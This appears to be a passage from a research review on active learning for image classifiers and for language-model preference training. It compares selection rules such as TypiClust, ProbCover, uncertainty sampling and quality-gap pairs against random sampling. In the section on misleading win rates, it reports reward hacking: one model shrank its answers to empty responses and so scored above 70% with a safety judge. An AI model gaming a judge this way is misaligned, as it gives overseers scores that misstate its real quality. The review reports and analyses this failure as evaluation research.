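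Hacohen and Weinshall (2023), in *How to Select Which Active Learning Strategy is Best Suited*, use an example with E(x) = exp(−0.1x), two regions of equal size and α = 0.05. Working out the total error for three ways of dividing the labels gives this:

| Share of labels in the easy region | 20 labels | 63 labels | 200 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 59.9% | 46.7% | 38.9% |
| 50% (random sampling) | 66.0% | 44.9% | 30.3% |
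| 25% | 76.7% | 49.8% | 24.0% |

At about 63 labels, random sampling divides the labels best, so any selection rule that favors either region does worse. The model is very simplified because it assumes that a label in one region gives no information about the other. The best strategy also reverses if the easy region is rare enough, which here means under about 5% of the pool.

### TypiClust and ProbCover

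A barely trained model can't reliably identify the easy examples, so Hacohen and colleagues look for typical ones instead, which requires no labels. Their method, TypiClust, has three steps:

1. Pretrain a network on the unlabelled pool, and use its internal features to measure how similar two examples are.
2. Divide the pool into as many clusters as there will be labels after this round.
3. Take the largest clusters that contain no labelled example, and from each pick the example with the smallest average distance to its 20 nearest neighbours.

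Clustering keeps the batch varied, and picking the most typical example from each cluster avoids outliers. Picking a random member of each cluster did worse than using both steps, and so did picking the most typical examples without clustering.

With only 10 labels on CIFAR-10, a semi-supervised network reached 93.2% accuracy when TypiClust chose the images, which Hacohen and colleagues describe as a 39.4% improvement over random selection. Much of this improvement is probably again due to random samples missing classes, since ten random images cover only about 6.5 of the ten classes on average. But TypiClust clearly beat random sets that were balanced across classes, so the choice of image within each class mattered too. This qualifies Mittal and colleagues' result, because none of the selection rules they combined with semi-supervised learning looked for typical examples.

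Chen and colleagues' own method is similar. It clusters the images, then picks those that a network is worst at telling apart from others, on the theory that they share the most common features. It beat random sampling by 1.8 points of AUC with about 90 tissue slides, 2.6 points with about 35 organ scans and 5.2 points with about 12 blood cells.

Yehuda, Dekel and colleagues (2022), in *Active Learning Through a Covering Lens*, derive a related method, ProbCover, from a bound on error. Suppose a classifier gives each example the label of its nearest labelled neighbour. Draw a ball of radius δ around every labelled example. Then

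error ≤ (1 − coverage) + (1 − purity)

Coverage is the share of examples within radius δ of at least one selected example, and purity is the share of examples whose own ball of radius δ contains only one class. A larger radius raises coverage but lowers purity. Coreset in effect looks for the smallest radius that covers every example. This works poorly with five labels, because the balls have to be huge and the selected points are mostly outliers. ProbCover instead fixes the radius and covers as many examples as possible by repeatedly picking the one with the most uncovered neighbours. To set the radius without labels, Yehuda and colleagues treat clusters as classes and choose the largest radius at which 95% of the balls are pure.

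Hacohen and Weinshall compared these methods with older ones at three budgets, training ten networks for each. The accuracies on CIFAR-10 were:

| Labels | Random | TypiClust | ProbCover | BADGE | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 31.8% | 34.1% | 35.1% | 31.3% | 30.2% |
| 8,000 | 76.0% | 75.7% | 76.1% | 76.5% | 76.1% |
| 30,000 | 87.2% | 87.1% | 87.1% | 88.1% | 87.8% |

The pattern matches the theory, even at the middle budget, where hardly any method beats random sampling. On a 50-class subset of ImageNet, ProbCover scored 2.1 points higher than random sampling with 200 labels and 2.1 points lower with 30,000.

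Random sampling on CIFAR-10 gained about 8.3 points per doubling between 200 and 8,000 labels, so ProbCover's 3.3-point lead implies that it needs roughly 76% as many labels as random sampling to reach the same accuracy. BADGE's lead at 30,000 labels implies about 90%. The proportional saving is larger at the smaller budget, but it amounts to about 60 labels, compared with more than 3,000 for BADGE. Saving 60 labels is worthwhile if each one takes a radiologist an hour, but good training matters more, since Lüth and colleagues' tuned network reached 44% with 200 training labels, 12 points above this random baseline.

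### Finding out when to switch

If typical examples suit small budgets and uncertain ones suit large budgets, a team should label typical examples first and switch to uncertain ones later. But the right time to switch depends on the data and the model, and nobody knows it in advance.

Hacohen and Weinshall's method, SelectAL, uses the labels already collected to choose which kind of example to label next. It retrains the model after removing about 5% of the labeled examples, and compares the effect of removing typical, unusual or random ones. If removing typical examples hurts the model most, it selects more typical examples to label. In their experiments, it chose ProbCover for the early rounds, then random sampling, then BADGE, and did about as well as the best single rule at every budget.

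The test needs labelled examples on which to measure the damage. With 100 such images and an accuracy of 32%, the standard error is about 4.7 points, which is more than ProbCover's whole lead over random sampling. Comparing the models on the same images and repeating the runs would help, but not enough to make such a small difference easy to see. Bae, Oliveira and Sutherland (2024), in *Uncertainty Herding*, tried to replicate SelectAL and got inconsistent estimates of the right moment, with much worse accuracy than Hacohen and Weinshall had reported. (They had to write their own version, because the original code wasn't public.)

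Their alternative changes gradually, so it never has to identify a moment. It chooses labels to maximise

average over the pool of [ uncertainty of x × similarity of x to its closest labelled example ]

When labels are few, a calibration step makes the model's uncertainty scores nearly equal, so the rule chooses examples that cover the pool. As labels accumulate, the scores spread out and the distance at which two examples count as similar shrinks, so the rule turns into uncertainty sampling. The labels used for calibration are then returned to the training set. Bae and colleagues report that the method matched or beat the best alternatives at essentially all budgets on five image collections. When they held the calibration and distance settings fixed, it lost to a pure coverage rule at small budgets and to margin sampling at large ones.

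An active method can have a second cold start if it must also learn how to select examples. *Adaptive Active Learning for Regression via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a reinforcement-learning agent to adjust the selection rule as labels come in. On two datasets of 308 and 500 examples, labelling ended before the agent had learned enough, and the method only matched a simple fixed rule.

*A Mechanism-Driven Theory of Phase Transitions in Active Learning* (Machnio, Nielsen and Mehdipour Ghazi, 2026) gives the most ambitious account of why the best selection rule changes during labelling. It starts from a bound on a model's error with four terms: error on the labelled examples, the mismatch between those examples and the whole pool, the complexity of the model, and a term that shrinks as labels accumulate. The paper argues that the largest term changes during labelling, and that the best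 rule is the one that reduces it. On this account, the mismatch is largest early on, which favours TypiClust. Selecting for coverage matters most in the middle, and selecting for uncertainty matters most at the end.

Machnio and colleagues tracked stand-ins for these terms and fitted straight-line segments to find where the trends changed:

| Dataset | First change | Second change |
|---|---|---|
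| CIFAR-10 | 5,000 labels | 8,300 labels |
| CIFAR-100 | 6,700 | 37,900 |
| CIFAR-100 with pretrained features | 700 | 11,000 |
| ISIC (skin lesions) | 7,000 | 10,000 |

On CIFAR-100, TypiClust led by about 2% in accuracy early on, while uncertainty rules and hybrids, including Bae and colleagues' method, had the highest final accuracy. This fits the general pattern, but not the claim that the gradual method is best at every budget.

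The exact boundaries are less reliable. The researchers chose three phases, but their statistical criterion, which penalises extra segments, favoured five in all four cases. With two segments, the only boundary on CIFAR-100 falls at 17,700 labels. A labelling team also couldn't calculate the boundaries during labelling, because one of the measures compares the labelled examples with the true class frequencies of the whole dataset, and the researchers standardised the measures over the entire run. They did show that switching rules at the boundaries worked better than using one rule throughout, but they had to find the boundaries from completed runs first.

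### How much pretrained features help

With pretrained features, these changes happen with fewer labels. In Machnio and colleagues' table, pretrained features moved the first boundary on CIFAR-100 from 6,700 labels to 700. They also make it possible to use TypiClust and ProbCover from the first label, since neither needs a trained classifier.

Both methods depend heavily on the quality of those features. When Yehuda and colleagues measured distances between raw pixels, ProbCover's accuracy dropped sharply. Machnio and colleagues found that, with the same number of labels on 100 ImageNet classes, TypiClust passed 50% accuracy using one set of pretrained features but barely beat random sampling using another. A team choosing between feature extractors would need labels to find out which works better.

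Pretraining doesn't reliably rescue the older rules. Chen and colleagues found that it raised accuracy in every round, but that the cold start remained. Models that were better after 20 labelled images still tended to be better after 50, so a poor first batch continued to cost them. (Some of that correlation is inevitable, because the 50 images include the first 20.)

Active selection has done better in more recent studies. *Active In-Context Learning for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) tested TabPFN, a pretrained model that makes predictions about tables from labelled rows in its input, without retraining. With at most 100 labels, TabPFN combined with active selection had the best learning curve on 15 of 20 datasets. But no single selection rule was consistently best, and random rows did at least as well as chosen ones on three of the datasets. In *From Cold Start to Active Learning* (2026),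 a study of outlining structures in medical scans, clustering on pretrained features reached an overlap score of 0.956, compared with 0.941 for entropy and 0.922 for random selection.

### Cold start with human preferences

A reward model usually begins as a pretrained language model, so it has good features before anyone labels a pair. Those features probably distinguish cautious answers from confident ones and short answers from long ones, but they don't show which differences matter to the annotators. If researchers add a new output layer with random weights, the first predictions reflect those weights, and a pair has a predicted probability of 0.5 only by chance. With DPO, every implicit reward starts at zero, so every pair starts at 0.5 and uncertainty sampling can't rank them. An ensemble fine-tuned from one pretrained model may not help much if its members make the same mistakes.

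Image methods based on coverage don't transfer directly to preference pairs, though coverage seems a natural way to start. Preference pairs have no classes to cover. If a team represents each pair by the difference between its two responses' features, swapping the responses reverses the sign of the difference. The differences are therefore spread symmetrically around zero, and the densest region could well be near zero, where the two responses are almost the same. TypiClust might then select near-copies for people to compare. Clustering the prompts and choosing clearly different responses to each would avoid this.

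In Zhao and Jun's experiment on Anthropic's preference data, uncertainty sampling started slowly but D-optimal design did not, which fits the pattern from images. A fully trained reward model might behave differently from their linear score, though.

It is an open question how many random labels a team should collect before it trusts the model's uncertainty. A limited search found no study that varies the size of the seed set when training language models on preferences. The closest match is *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (Zhang, Chaudhari and da Silva, 2026), which chooses which steps in recorded behaviour should receive a reward label, favouring uncertain steps that can lead to valuable situations. Starting with 64, 200 or 400 labels barely changed how much feedback the method needed. However, its labels are numerical rewards, each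 of which carries more information than a choice between two responses.

*Cold-Start Active Preference Learning in Socio-Economic Domains* (2025) uses comparisons, with a model built from decision trees. It tests random pairs, uncertainty sampling from scratch, and uncertainty sampling after a warm-up that needs no labels. It doesn't test random pairs after the warm-up, so if the full method beats random sampling, the warm-up alone could be the reason.

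How long the cold start lasts on preference data matters much more for small projects than for large ones. If it lasted about 700 labels, as it did on CIFAR-100 with pretrained features, a project the size of Stiennon and colleagues', with 64,832 comparisons, would get past it after labelling about 1% of them. A project that could collect only 300 specialist judgements would end before the cold start did.

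## Does asking about uncertain comparisons beat random when training language models?

The evidence is mixed on whether asking people about the comparisons a language model is unsure of beats choosing comparisons at random. It ought to help once the model has enough labels to get past the cold start, but while some experiments with a random baseline found gains of a few points, others found none. In the broadest set of tests, random sampling won more often than it lost. Some methods labeled "uncertainty-based" don't ask about uncertain comparisons at all, and the best-documented gain came from asking about comparisons where the model was confident.

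### Before language models

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained programs to play Atari games and control simulated robots. They showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips and asked which behaviour was better. They trained an ensemble of three reward models on the answers. To choose the next questions, they drew ten times as many pairs as they needed and kept those on which the three models' predictions varied most.

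Christiano and colleagues also ran a version that chose its questions at random, with five runs of 700 labels on each robot task and three runs of 5,500 labels on each game. A program supplied these labels by picking the clip that had earned more reward, so they contained no human errors. The researchers call their uncertainty measure crude and report that it did worse than random questions on some tasks. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, say it helped on about three-quarters of the tasks.

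Other choices seem to have mattered more. Comparing single frames instead of clips made each label much less useful on the robot tasks. Collecting all the labels at the start was worse still, and on Pong it sometimes produced a player that avoided losing points but never tried to score. *LEMUR* (2026) similarly reports that, with a newer method, picking the most uncertain pairs from ten times as many candidates gave a modest gain, but the length of the behaviour shown in each question made a bigger difference.

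The gain may also be limited to a middle range of label budgets. In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023), choosing questions by ensemble disagreement scored 41.6 on a simulated running robot, compared with 34.2 for random questions, when both began with 50 labels. The gap was smaller with 25 or 100 starting labels. The paper's explanation is that 25 labels are too few to train a useful ensemble, while 100 are enough to train a good reward model without selecting questions.

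### A careful test on summaries

Gleave and Irving tried the same idea on text. They used the comparisons of Reddit summaries that Stiennon and colleagues had collected from people, with 92,858 in the pool, and trained a reward model with 417 million parameters. For each label, they drew 16 comparisons at random and applied one of four rules:

- **Random:** take any of the 16.
- **Uncertainty:** take the comparison whose predicted probability is closest to 50%.
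- **Variance:** take the comparison on which an ensemble of reward models disagrees most.
- **Thompson:** pick one model from the ensemble at random and take the comparison for which it predicts the highest reward.

They ran each rule five times, up to 4,096 labels. No rule produced significantly more accurate reward models than random sampling at either 1,024 or 4,096 labels. This was true both on new Reddit posts and on summaries of news articles, a kind of text the models hadn't trained on.

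Gleave and Irving think the uncertainty rule failed because it tended to select pairs that people disagree on, where a label teaches the model little. The variance rule is meant to avoid such pairs, but it failed too. To see why, they checked whether the ensemble's disagreement was related to its errors.

They trained a reward model on the whole dataset and treated its predictions as the truth. They then drew artificial labels from those predictions and trained ensembles on part of the data. Because they knew the true probability for every pair, they could measure exactly how wrong each ensemble was. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.25 with three models in the ensemble and reached at most 0.36 with 42. Even at 0.36, disagreement accounted for only about 13% of the variation in error.

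They suspect that the models in an ensemble were too alike. Each began as a copy of the same pretrained language model, differing only in its new final layer and the random half of the training data it received. They say that staying close to the pretrained model lets each copy learn from few labels, but also leaves the copies prone to the same errors. They suggest pretraining several separate models, which would take a lot of computation, or finding a way to imitate an ensemble of thousands with little computation.

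Gleave and Irving's diagnosis fits a later result. Zhao and Jun's greedy rule, which did beat random sampling on human labels, used a linear score whose uncertainty can be calculated with a formula, without an ensemble. But the two experiments differ in too many other ways for the comparison to confirm the diagnosis.

The lack of a significant gain also doesn't rule out a real saving. When Gleave and Irving trained the 417-million-parameter model on the full dataset, it agreed with the human labellers on 61.8% of test comparisons (95% confidence interval ±3 points). If the active runs varied as much, the experiment could easily have missed a two-point lead. Stiennon and colleagues found that accuracy on this data rose 1.1 points with each doubling of labels. At that rate, a two-point lead would save about 70% of the labels.

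The reward model was also weak. After 93,000 labels it was right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so its uncertainty at 4,096 labels may have been close to meaningless. Larger reward models may do better, since the correlation between disagreement and error rose modestly with model size. Gleave and Irving add that they could choose only from stored pairs of summaries, and that newly written pairs might have been more informative.

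### A gain from confident comparisons

Muldrew and colleagues trained two models with roughly 800 million parameters, one to continue film reviews in a positive tone and the other to summarise Reddit posts. Under their rule, annotators label the pairs the model is most confident about. In each round, the researchers added 128 labels and restarted training from the original model. They ran each experiment nine times, more than any other language-model study here reports.

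GPT-4 supplied the labels and also judged the results on 1,024 test prompts. It compared the reviews with those of the original model, and the summaries with ones that people had written. The win rates were:

| Task and number of labels | Random | Uncertain prompts | Confident pairs | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 128 | 67% | 68% | 68% | 68% |
| Reviews, 256 | 76% | 74% | 82% | 81% |
| Reviews, 512 | 84% | 84% | 87% | 89% |
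| Reviews, 768 | 88% | 89% | 90% | 92% |
| Summaries, 128 | 51% | 51% | 52% | 53% |
| Summaries, 256 | 55% | 57% | 56% | 55% |
| Summaries, 384 | 55% | 56% | 58% | 59% |
| Summaries, 512 | 56% | 58% | 60% | 59% |

Choosing prompts by the model's uncertainty about how to respond beat random by only about 0.6 points on average. Choosing confident pairs beat random by an average of 2.6 points. There was almost no difference in the first round, as expected, because the rule can't rank pairs before training starts. The standard errors are between 0.3 and 1.7 points.

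On the reviews, these leads amount to a moderate saving in labels. Interpolating between the random-sampling results gives the confident-pairs rule a label ratio of about 0.6 at 256 labels and 0.74 at 512. On the summaries, random sampling gained only one point between 256 and 512 labels, about the size of the standard errors, so any ratio would be close to a guess.

Muldrew and colleagues also looked at the pairs the rule had picked and found, as they had hoped, that the model had confidently ranked many of them the wrong way round. But they didn't test the opposite rule, so their results can't show whether asking about near-ties would have worked as well or better.

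Later papers may have tested a different rule under the same name. *CoAct* (2026) uses Muldrew and colleagues' rule as a baseline, but describes it as choosing the pairs with the *lowest* certainty. If the code matches the description, the baseline is ordinary uncertainty sampling.

### Half the labels, with help from the model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (2024) claims a larger saving. Its method, ADPO, asks for a label only when the two responses' implicit rewards differ by less than a threshold. The main setting is a threshold of 1.5, so ADPO asks only when the model gives neither response more than an 82% chance of winning. For the other pairs, ADPO trains on the model's own prediction as if it were a label.

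The paper tested this on a 7-billion-parameter model and a dataset of 62,000 pairs. It measured the average score on six standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness, so the results don't directly show whether people would prefer the model's answers.

| Training | Labels used | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 0 | 57.29 |
| DPO, part-way through | 35,700 | 58.60 |
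| DPO, whole dataset | 62,000 | 58.66 |
| ADPO without the model's own labels | 38,000 to 43,000 | 58.44 to 58.50 |
| ADPO | 32,000 | 59.01 |

With about half as many labels, ADPO did better than DPO trained on the whole dataset. However, DPO came within 0.06 points of its own final score after 35,700 labels, without selecting which comparisons to label. On this measure, a team could therefore have saved most of the second half of the labels by stopping early.

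Selecting uncertain pairs didn't help on its own. When ADPO discarded the confident pairs instead of labelling them with the model's own predictions, it scored slightly below ordinary DPO at all three thresholds tested, despite using more labels than the part-way checkpoint. The improvement came from training on those predictions, but the paper doesn't include a random baseline that also gets machine labels.

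ADPO's overall gain of 0.35 points over full DPO also depends on one of the six tests. ADPO scored 3.6 points higher on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, but 0.3 points lower on average across the other five. Its overall score ranged from 58.1 to 59.0 across four thresholds, and the headline result uses the threshold with the highest score. The paper reports single scores with no spread across runs, so it isn't clear that the gain would appear again.

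### Rules based on gradients

Lin and colleagues tested ActiveDPO, which selects pairs whose gradients point in new directions, against random selection, Muldrew and colleagues' rule and an earlier method called APO. They used three models with 2 to 7 billion parameters on two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and answering questions from the WebGPT dataset. In each round, the model wrote three responses to each of 1,000 prompts, giving 3,000 pairs, and each method chose 50 of them for labelling.

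Models trained with ActiveDPO consistently earned higher average rewards than models trained with the other methods, although on one model and task the lead had disappeared by the last round. Lin and colleagues show the results only in plots and don't state the number of runs. The reward model that supplied the labels also scored the trained models, on just 100 prompts per task. The experiment therefore shows that ActiveDPO learned one reward model's preferences quickly, but people's preferences may be harder to learn.

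The comparison with APO has another flaw. Lin and colleagues kept APO on its original set of responses while the other methods used fresh ones, so APO's weaker results may come from stale data rather than its selection rule.

Muldrew and colleagues' rule did well on Gemma, but on Llama-2 it started well and then fell below random sampling. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the model soon ranking most of the pairs it is confident about correctly, so labelling them teaches it almost nothing.

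Belakaria and colleagues provide the most direct evidence for asking about uncertain comparisons. Their Sharpe-ratio rules, SHARP and W-SHARP, rank pairs in the same order as margin sampling, so they select near-ties. They tested both rules on three models, the largest with 8 billion parameters, and on two datasets of human preferences. From every 384 pairs, each rule picked 64 for training, up to a total of 28,672. The baseline was ordinary DPO with the same number of pairs and the same settings.

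GPT-4o compared each model's responses with the ones people had preferred in the dataset twice, reversing their order the second time. Both rules beat ordinary DPO in all six combinations of model and dataset, by up to 5%. That maximum overstates the method's advantage because it is the best of 84 comparisons (six combinations, seven checkpoints and two rules). The paper's description of the experiments also doesn't give the number of runs. But the consistent lead across all six combinations is harder to attribute to chance.

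Belakaria and colleagues found that their two rules performed about equally, and concluded that weighting the possible answers by the model's own predictions doesn't help. A simpler explanation is that the two rules are equivalent, so their results differ only by chance.

Gleave and Irving's uncertainty rule is also margin sampling, but it did no better than random sampling on human labels. Scale may explain the difference. Belakaria and colleagues used seven times as many labels and mostly much larger models, which should give better estimates of uncertainty. They also chose one pair in six, while Gleave and Irving chose one in 16. Less selective sampling includes fewer pairs that are close to a coin toss.

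### A broader test with newer models

In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest comparison. They trained four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters to be harmless, to be helpful or to follow general instructions, with about 10,000 examples for each aim. They used online DPO, in which the current model keeps writing new responses for labelling. They gave random and active selection the same prompts, starting models and label budgets, and ran each combination three times.

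They used several judge models instead of people to supply the labels and then to measure the trained model's win rate against the same model before preference training. The judges were DeBERTa, a small, weak reward model; Skywork, a stronger reward model; Beaver, which specialises in safety; and three versions of GPT-5. The active method was Muldrew and colleagues' combined rule, which picks uncertain prompts and then confident pairs.

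Counting which method had the higher average win rate in each of their 27 comparisons gives this:

| Judge | Comparisons | Active selection higher | Random higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 9 | 2 | 7 |
| Skywork | 9 | 5 | 4 |
| Beaver | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-5 versions | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| All | 27 | 10 | 17 |

Oh and colleagues conclude that active selection has no consistent advantage. With the GPT-5 judges, which are probably the best of these stand-ins for people, active selection did worse than random sampling in all six comparisons, by 3 to 19 points. When the full GPT-5 was the judge for training the 7-billion-parameter model, random sampling reached a win rate of 54.7% and active selection 49.0%, so the actively trained model was no better than before preference training. The standard deviations across runs were below one point.

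Lin and colleagues' explanation may apply here, because a rule that keeps choosing pairs the model already ranks correctly would change the model less than random sampling does. Oh and colleagues didn't test this explanation. They attributed the result to the models, which learned so much in pretraining and write such varied responses that almost any sample of pairs is informative.

### When the win rate misleads

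Oh and colleagues also tracked the models' accuracy on seven standard benchmarks, and found that it could fall sharply while the win rate rose. In one run, Gemma-2B learned to score well with the Beaver judge by writing less. Its average response shrank from 206 characters to four by step 300, and from step 500 all 16 sampled responses were empty. The win rate was then above 70%. Beaver judges safety, and it may have scored empty responses highly because they can't be harmful. With the DeBERTa judge, a Llama model answered a question about a chemical with a remark about an election.

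This also weakens other results. Lin and colleagues used the same DeBERTa reward model both to label and to score answers to WebGPT questions. Their runs used few labels, which leaves less opportunity for this kind of failure. Still, a higher reward from that model isn't strong evidence of better answers.

Active selection seemed to help in the settings where these collapses occurred. When Oh and colleagues trained Gemma-2B for harmlessness, random sampling lowered benchmark accuracy by an average of 9.6 points with Beaver and 12.4 points with DeBERTa, while active selection changed it by less than half a point. The 9.6-point average has a standard deviation of 15.9 points, about what would result if one of the three runs lost 29 points and the other two lost nothing. Oh and colleagues suggest that active selection may make training more stable when a model is prone to collapse.

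The rest of their results make this doubtful. In the instruction-following experiments, the pattern reversed for Llama-3.2-3B with DeBERTa as judge. Random sampling raised accuracy by 1.1 points, while active selection lowered it by 9.4, again with a huge spread between runs. With Skywork as judge, two other models lost more than nine points on average under both methods. Across all 27 comparisons, the spread in accuracy was large enough to suggest a collapse in six cases for random sampling and three for active selection. With three runs each, that difference could easily be due to chance.

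### What the comparison leaves open

One round of selection and training took 181 seconds with active selection, 20.2 times as long as the 9 seconds with random sampling. Oh and colleagues consider the extra time hard to justify, but that depends on who provides the labels. If the graphics processor costs $4 an hour, the extra 172 seconds cost about 19 cents per round, which is trivial compared with the cost of a batch of expert judgements. The delay matters more when labels come from a cheap judge model, or when people have to wait for the next batch.

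Oh and colleagues tested only one active rule, which they list as a limitation. Their study is good evidence against that rule for these models, but not against asking about near-ties, which the rule avoids. They also didn't test rules that seek variety, such as coreset or BADGE, or rules that compare a good response with a poor one, which Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues favour in *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026). The models Oh and colleagues tested had at most 7 billion parameters, and the prompts didn't cover programming or long chains of reasoning. They expect that larger models might gain even less from selection, but call this an open question.

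### How noise limits the saving

Label noise limits how much any selection rule can save, at least on the hardest problems. Let ν be the lowest error rate the model could reach, and ε the extra error a team will accept. In the standard worst-case theory, ignoring constants, random sampling needs ν/ε² labels and active learning needs at least ν²/ε². Active learning can therefore reduce the number of labels by a factor of at most about 1/ν, or roughly three if ν is 0.3.

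A simple example leads to the same formulas. Suppose people agree on most comparisons and the model already predicts those. The remaining fraction p are close calls of one kind, such as a short answer against a slightly fuller one, where people choose the more popular side with probability ½ + γ. The best predictor always picks the popular side and is wrong on p(½ − γ) of all comparisons, so ν is about p/2 when γ is small.

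Picking the unpopular side would add 2γp to the error. To keep the extra error below ε, the learner has to identify the popular side whenever γ is larger than ε/(2p). Telling which way a slightly biased coin leans takes about 1/γ² tosses, so the number of labels needed on close calls is about

1/γ² = 4p²/ε² ≈ 16ν²/ε²

An active learner can spend all its labels on close calls. Random sampling spends only a share p of its labels there, so it needs 1/p times as many:

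4p/ε² ≈ 8ν/ε²

The label ratio is therefore p, or about 2ν. With ν = 0.3 it is 0.6, so even a perfect selection rule saves only 40% of the labels in this example. That is a 1.7-fold gain, about half the gain from the formula without constants.

Applying this to real data requires estimating ν from how often annotators agree. ν differs from the disagreement rate because either person in a pair may be the one who departs from the majority view. In Stiennon and colleagues' check, researchers agreed with each other about 73% of the time. If the majority were the same size on every comparison, it would be 84%, and ν would be 0.16. If people were instead unanimous on some comparisons and evenly split on the rest, 54% would be even splits and ν would be 0.27. These are the lowest and highest values ν could take, provided that all annotators draw their answers from the same mix of opinions.

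| Who agreed with whom | Agreement | ν | Label ratio in the example (2ν) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers with each other | 73% | 0.16 to 0.27 | 0.32 to 0.54 |
| Labellers with researchers | 77% | 0.13 to 0.23 | 0.27 to 0.46 |
| GPT-4 with itself | 90% | 0.05 to 0.10 | 0.11 to 0.20 |

The last row uses Muldrew and colleagues' check, in which GPT-4 judged 50 pairs twice and gave the same answer more than 90% of the time, compared with about 60% for GPT-3.5. A selection rule can save more labels with a consistent judge model than with people, so an experiment with machine labels may overstate the saving a team would get with human labels. Christiano and colleagues' test of random questions had no noise.

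A weak model can tighten the limit, because ν also includes errors the model would make with any number of labels. Gleave and Irving's reward model disagreed with human labels 38% of the time after training on the whole dataset. If 38% was the lowest error it could reach, the label ratio in the example would be 0.76.

These figures apply only to problems as hard as the example, in which the remaining errors are concentrated where people are almost evenly split. They also hold only if ε is small compared with ν and the aim is to predict people's choices rather than to improve a language model's responses.

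With a different kind of noise, selection can save far more. Suppose all comparisons lie along a line, and that 70% of people prefer the first response on one side of some point and 30% on the other. The noise is 30% everywhere, so ν is again 0.3. An active learner can find the point by repeatedly halving the line, requesting labels for 35 comparisons near each midpoint. Ten halvings take 350 labels and locate the point to within a thousandth of the line, with about a 5% chance of choosing the wrong half at some step. A random sample of 350 would leave gaps about three times that wide, so even perfect labels couldn't locate the point as precisely.

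Preference data is probably closer to the first example, because people disagree most about near-ties, and those comparisons also determine where the boundary lies. Lin and colleagues also expect selection methods to perform about equally on very noisy data. But noise doesn't explain all the results, since Oh and colleagues found no consistent gain with machine labels, while Belakaria and colleagues found one with human labels. None of these studies trained the same models on the same pairs with both human and machine labels, so they don't directly measure how much human disagreement reduces the saving.

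## Does asking about pairs with a large quality gap do better?

Asking people to compare a good response with a clearly worse one works better than asking about random pairs when the labels are used to train a language model with DPO. In the largest test, 5,000 to 10,000 such pairs beat 60,000 random ones. That test also suggests that, for DPO on everyday requests, a team may not need labels at all. The advantage is much less certain when the labels are used to train a reward model.

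### Learning from two weak answers

These methods rest on the hypothesis, proposed in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025), that a model learns from the difference in quality within a pair. Neither response therefore has to be better than what the model can already write. Training the model to imitate the better response might make it worse, but training it to prefer that response to an even weaker one can make it write better responses than either.

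Their simplest experiment counted bold section headings. A small Llama model wrote 5.9 per response. Training it to imitate responses with three headings lowered this to 4.4. Training it with DPO to prefer three headings to two raised it to 81.1, because it turned nearly every word into a heading. Reversing the preference lowered the count to 1.1, and pairs with three headings on each side barely changed it. (The 81 headings are also a warning, since a model can follow a difference much further than anyone wants.)

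A realistic test used Tülu 3, an openly documented 8-billion-parameter model. Its makers collected responses mostly from strong models and had GPT-4o score them, at a cost of about $10,000. Geng and colleagues instead paired a response from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with one from a 1.5-billion-parameter version, and always marked the larger model's response as better. Preference training on these pairs raised the average score on 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4, compared with 63.0 for the original data. GPT-4o also preferred the larger model's response in 80.5% of the pairs, and training on GPT-4o's labels for the same pairs gave 62.9.

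Geng and colleagues also prove a version of the hypothesis for a simple classifier. Each model is a direction in a space with many dimensions, and its accuracy depends only on the cosine α of its angle to the correct direction. Training pushes the student towards the stronger teacher and away from the weaker one. The part of that push that points the right way is proportional to

(α_strong − α_weak)(1 − α_student²)

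This is positive whenever one teacher is better than the other. With cosines of 0.3 and 0.2, the teachers are right about 60% and 56% of the time, yet they can improve a student with a cosine of 0.6, which is right 70% of the time. The teachers' errors add noise, but in high dimensions they rarely line up with the student's own, so the student improves if training stops early enough.

A positive quality gap doesn't always improve the trained model. Geng and colleagues tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models and found that results improved with the average gap up to about 0.55 on a five-point quality scale, then levelled off. Pairing the largest model with the 14- or 32-billion-parameter one made the trained model worse than it was before training. They suspect that training taught it to avoid responses much better than its own. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) also reports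 that training on pairs from a 7-billion- and a 3-billion-parameter search model lowered a stronger model's score on a question-answering test by 1.3 points.

### Two meanings of a gap

Uncertainty sampling would skip most pairs with a large quality gap, because their winners are easy to predict. Both approaches can still be useful, because near-ties help most with predicting every preference, while pairs with a large gap give a language model more reliable examples of a better answer.

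The approaches also measure different gaps. *Instruction Quality Matters* (2026) argues that a model learns little from pairs with large gaps, because DPO gives almost no weight to a pair that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin. But that margin is measured in the model's implicit reward, which starts at zero, so two responses can differ greatly in quality before the model has learned to tell them apart. *Less is More* (2025) found only a weak correlation between implicit reward gaps and the gaps measured by a separate reward model.

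Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, combine the two into one score:

alignment potential = |r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)| − |r̂(x, y_w) − r̂(x, y_l)|

Here r is the separate reward model's score and r̂ is the implicit reward of the model in training. A pair ranks highest when its two responses differ a lot in quality, as measured by r, but little in r̂. Huang and colleagues trained two models on the top 40% of pairs, about 24,000. Compared with training on a random 40%, this raised the models' length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2 by 2.5 and 6.2 points, and their win rates on Arena-Hard by 4.7 and 7.1 points.

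The second pair of absolute value signs guards against bad labels. In one pair, the reward model favoured the wrong answer by 6.2 and the language model favoured the right one by 5.5. That pair scores 0.7 with the signs and would score 11.7, nearly seven times the average, without them. GPT-4 also agreed with the labels more often on pairs chosen by the full formula. Some of the "confident mistakes" that Muldrew and colleagues' rule selects may therefore be labelling errors.

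Huang and colleagues' score requires a reward model to rate both responses, so by itself it reduces training but not annotation. To reduce annotation, a team has to predict which pairs have a large quality gap before anyone judges them.

### How ActiveUltraFeedback picks a pair

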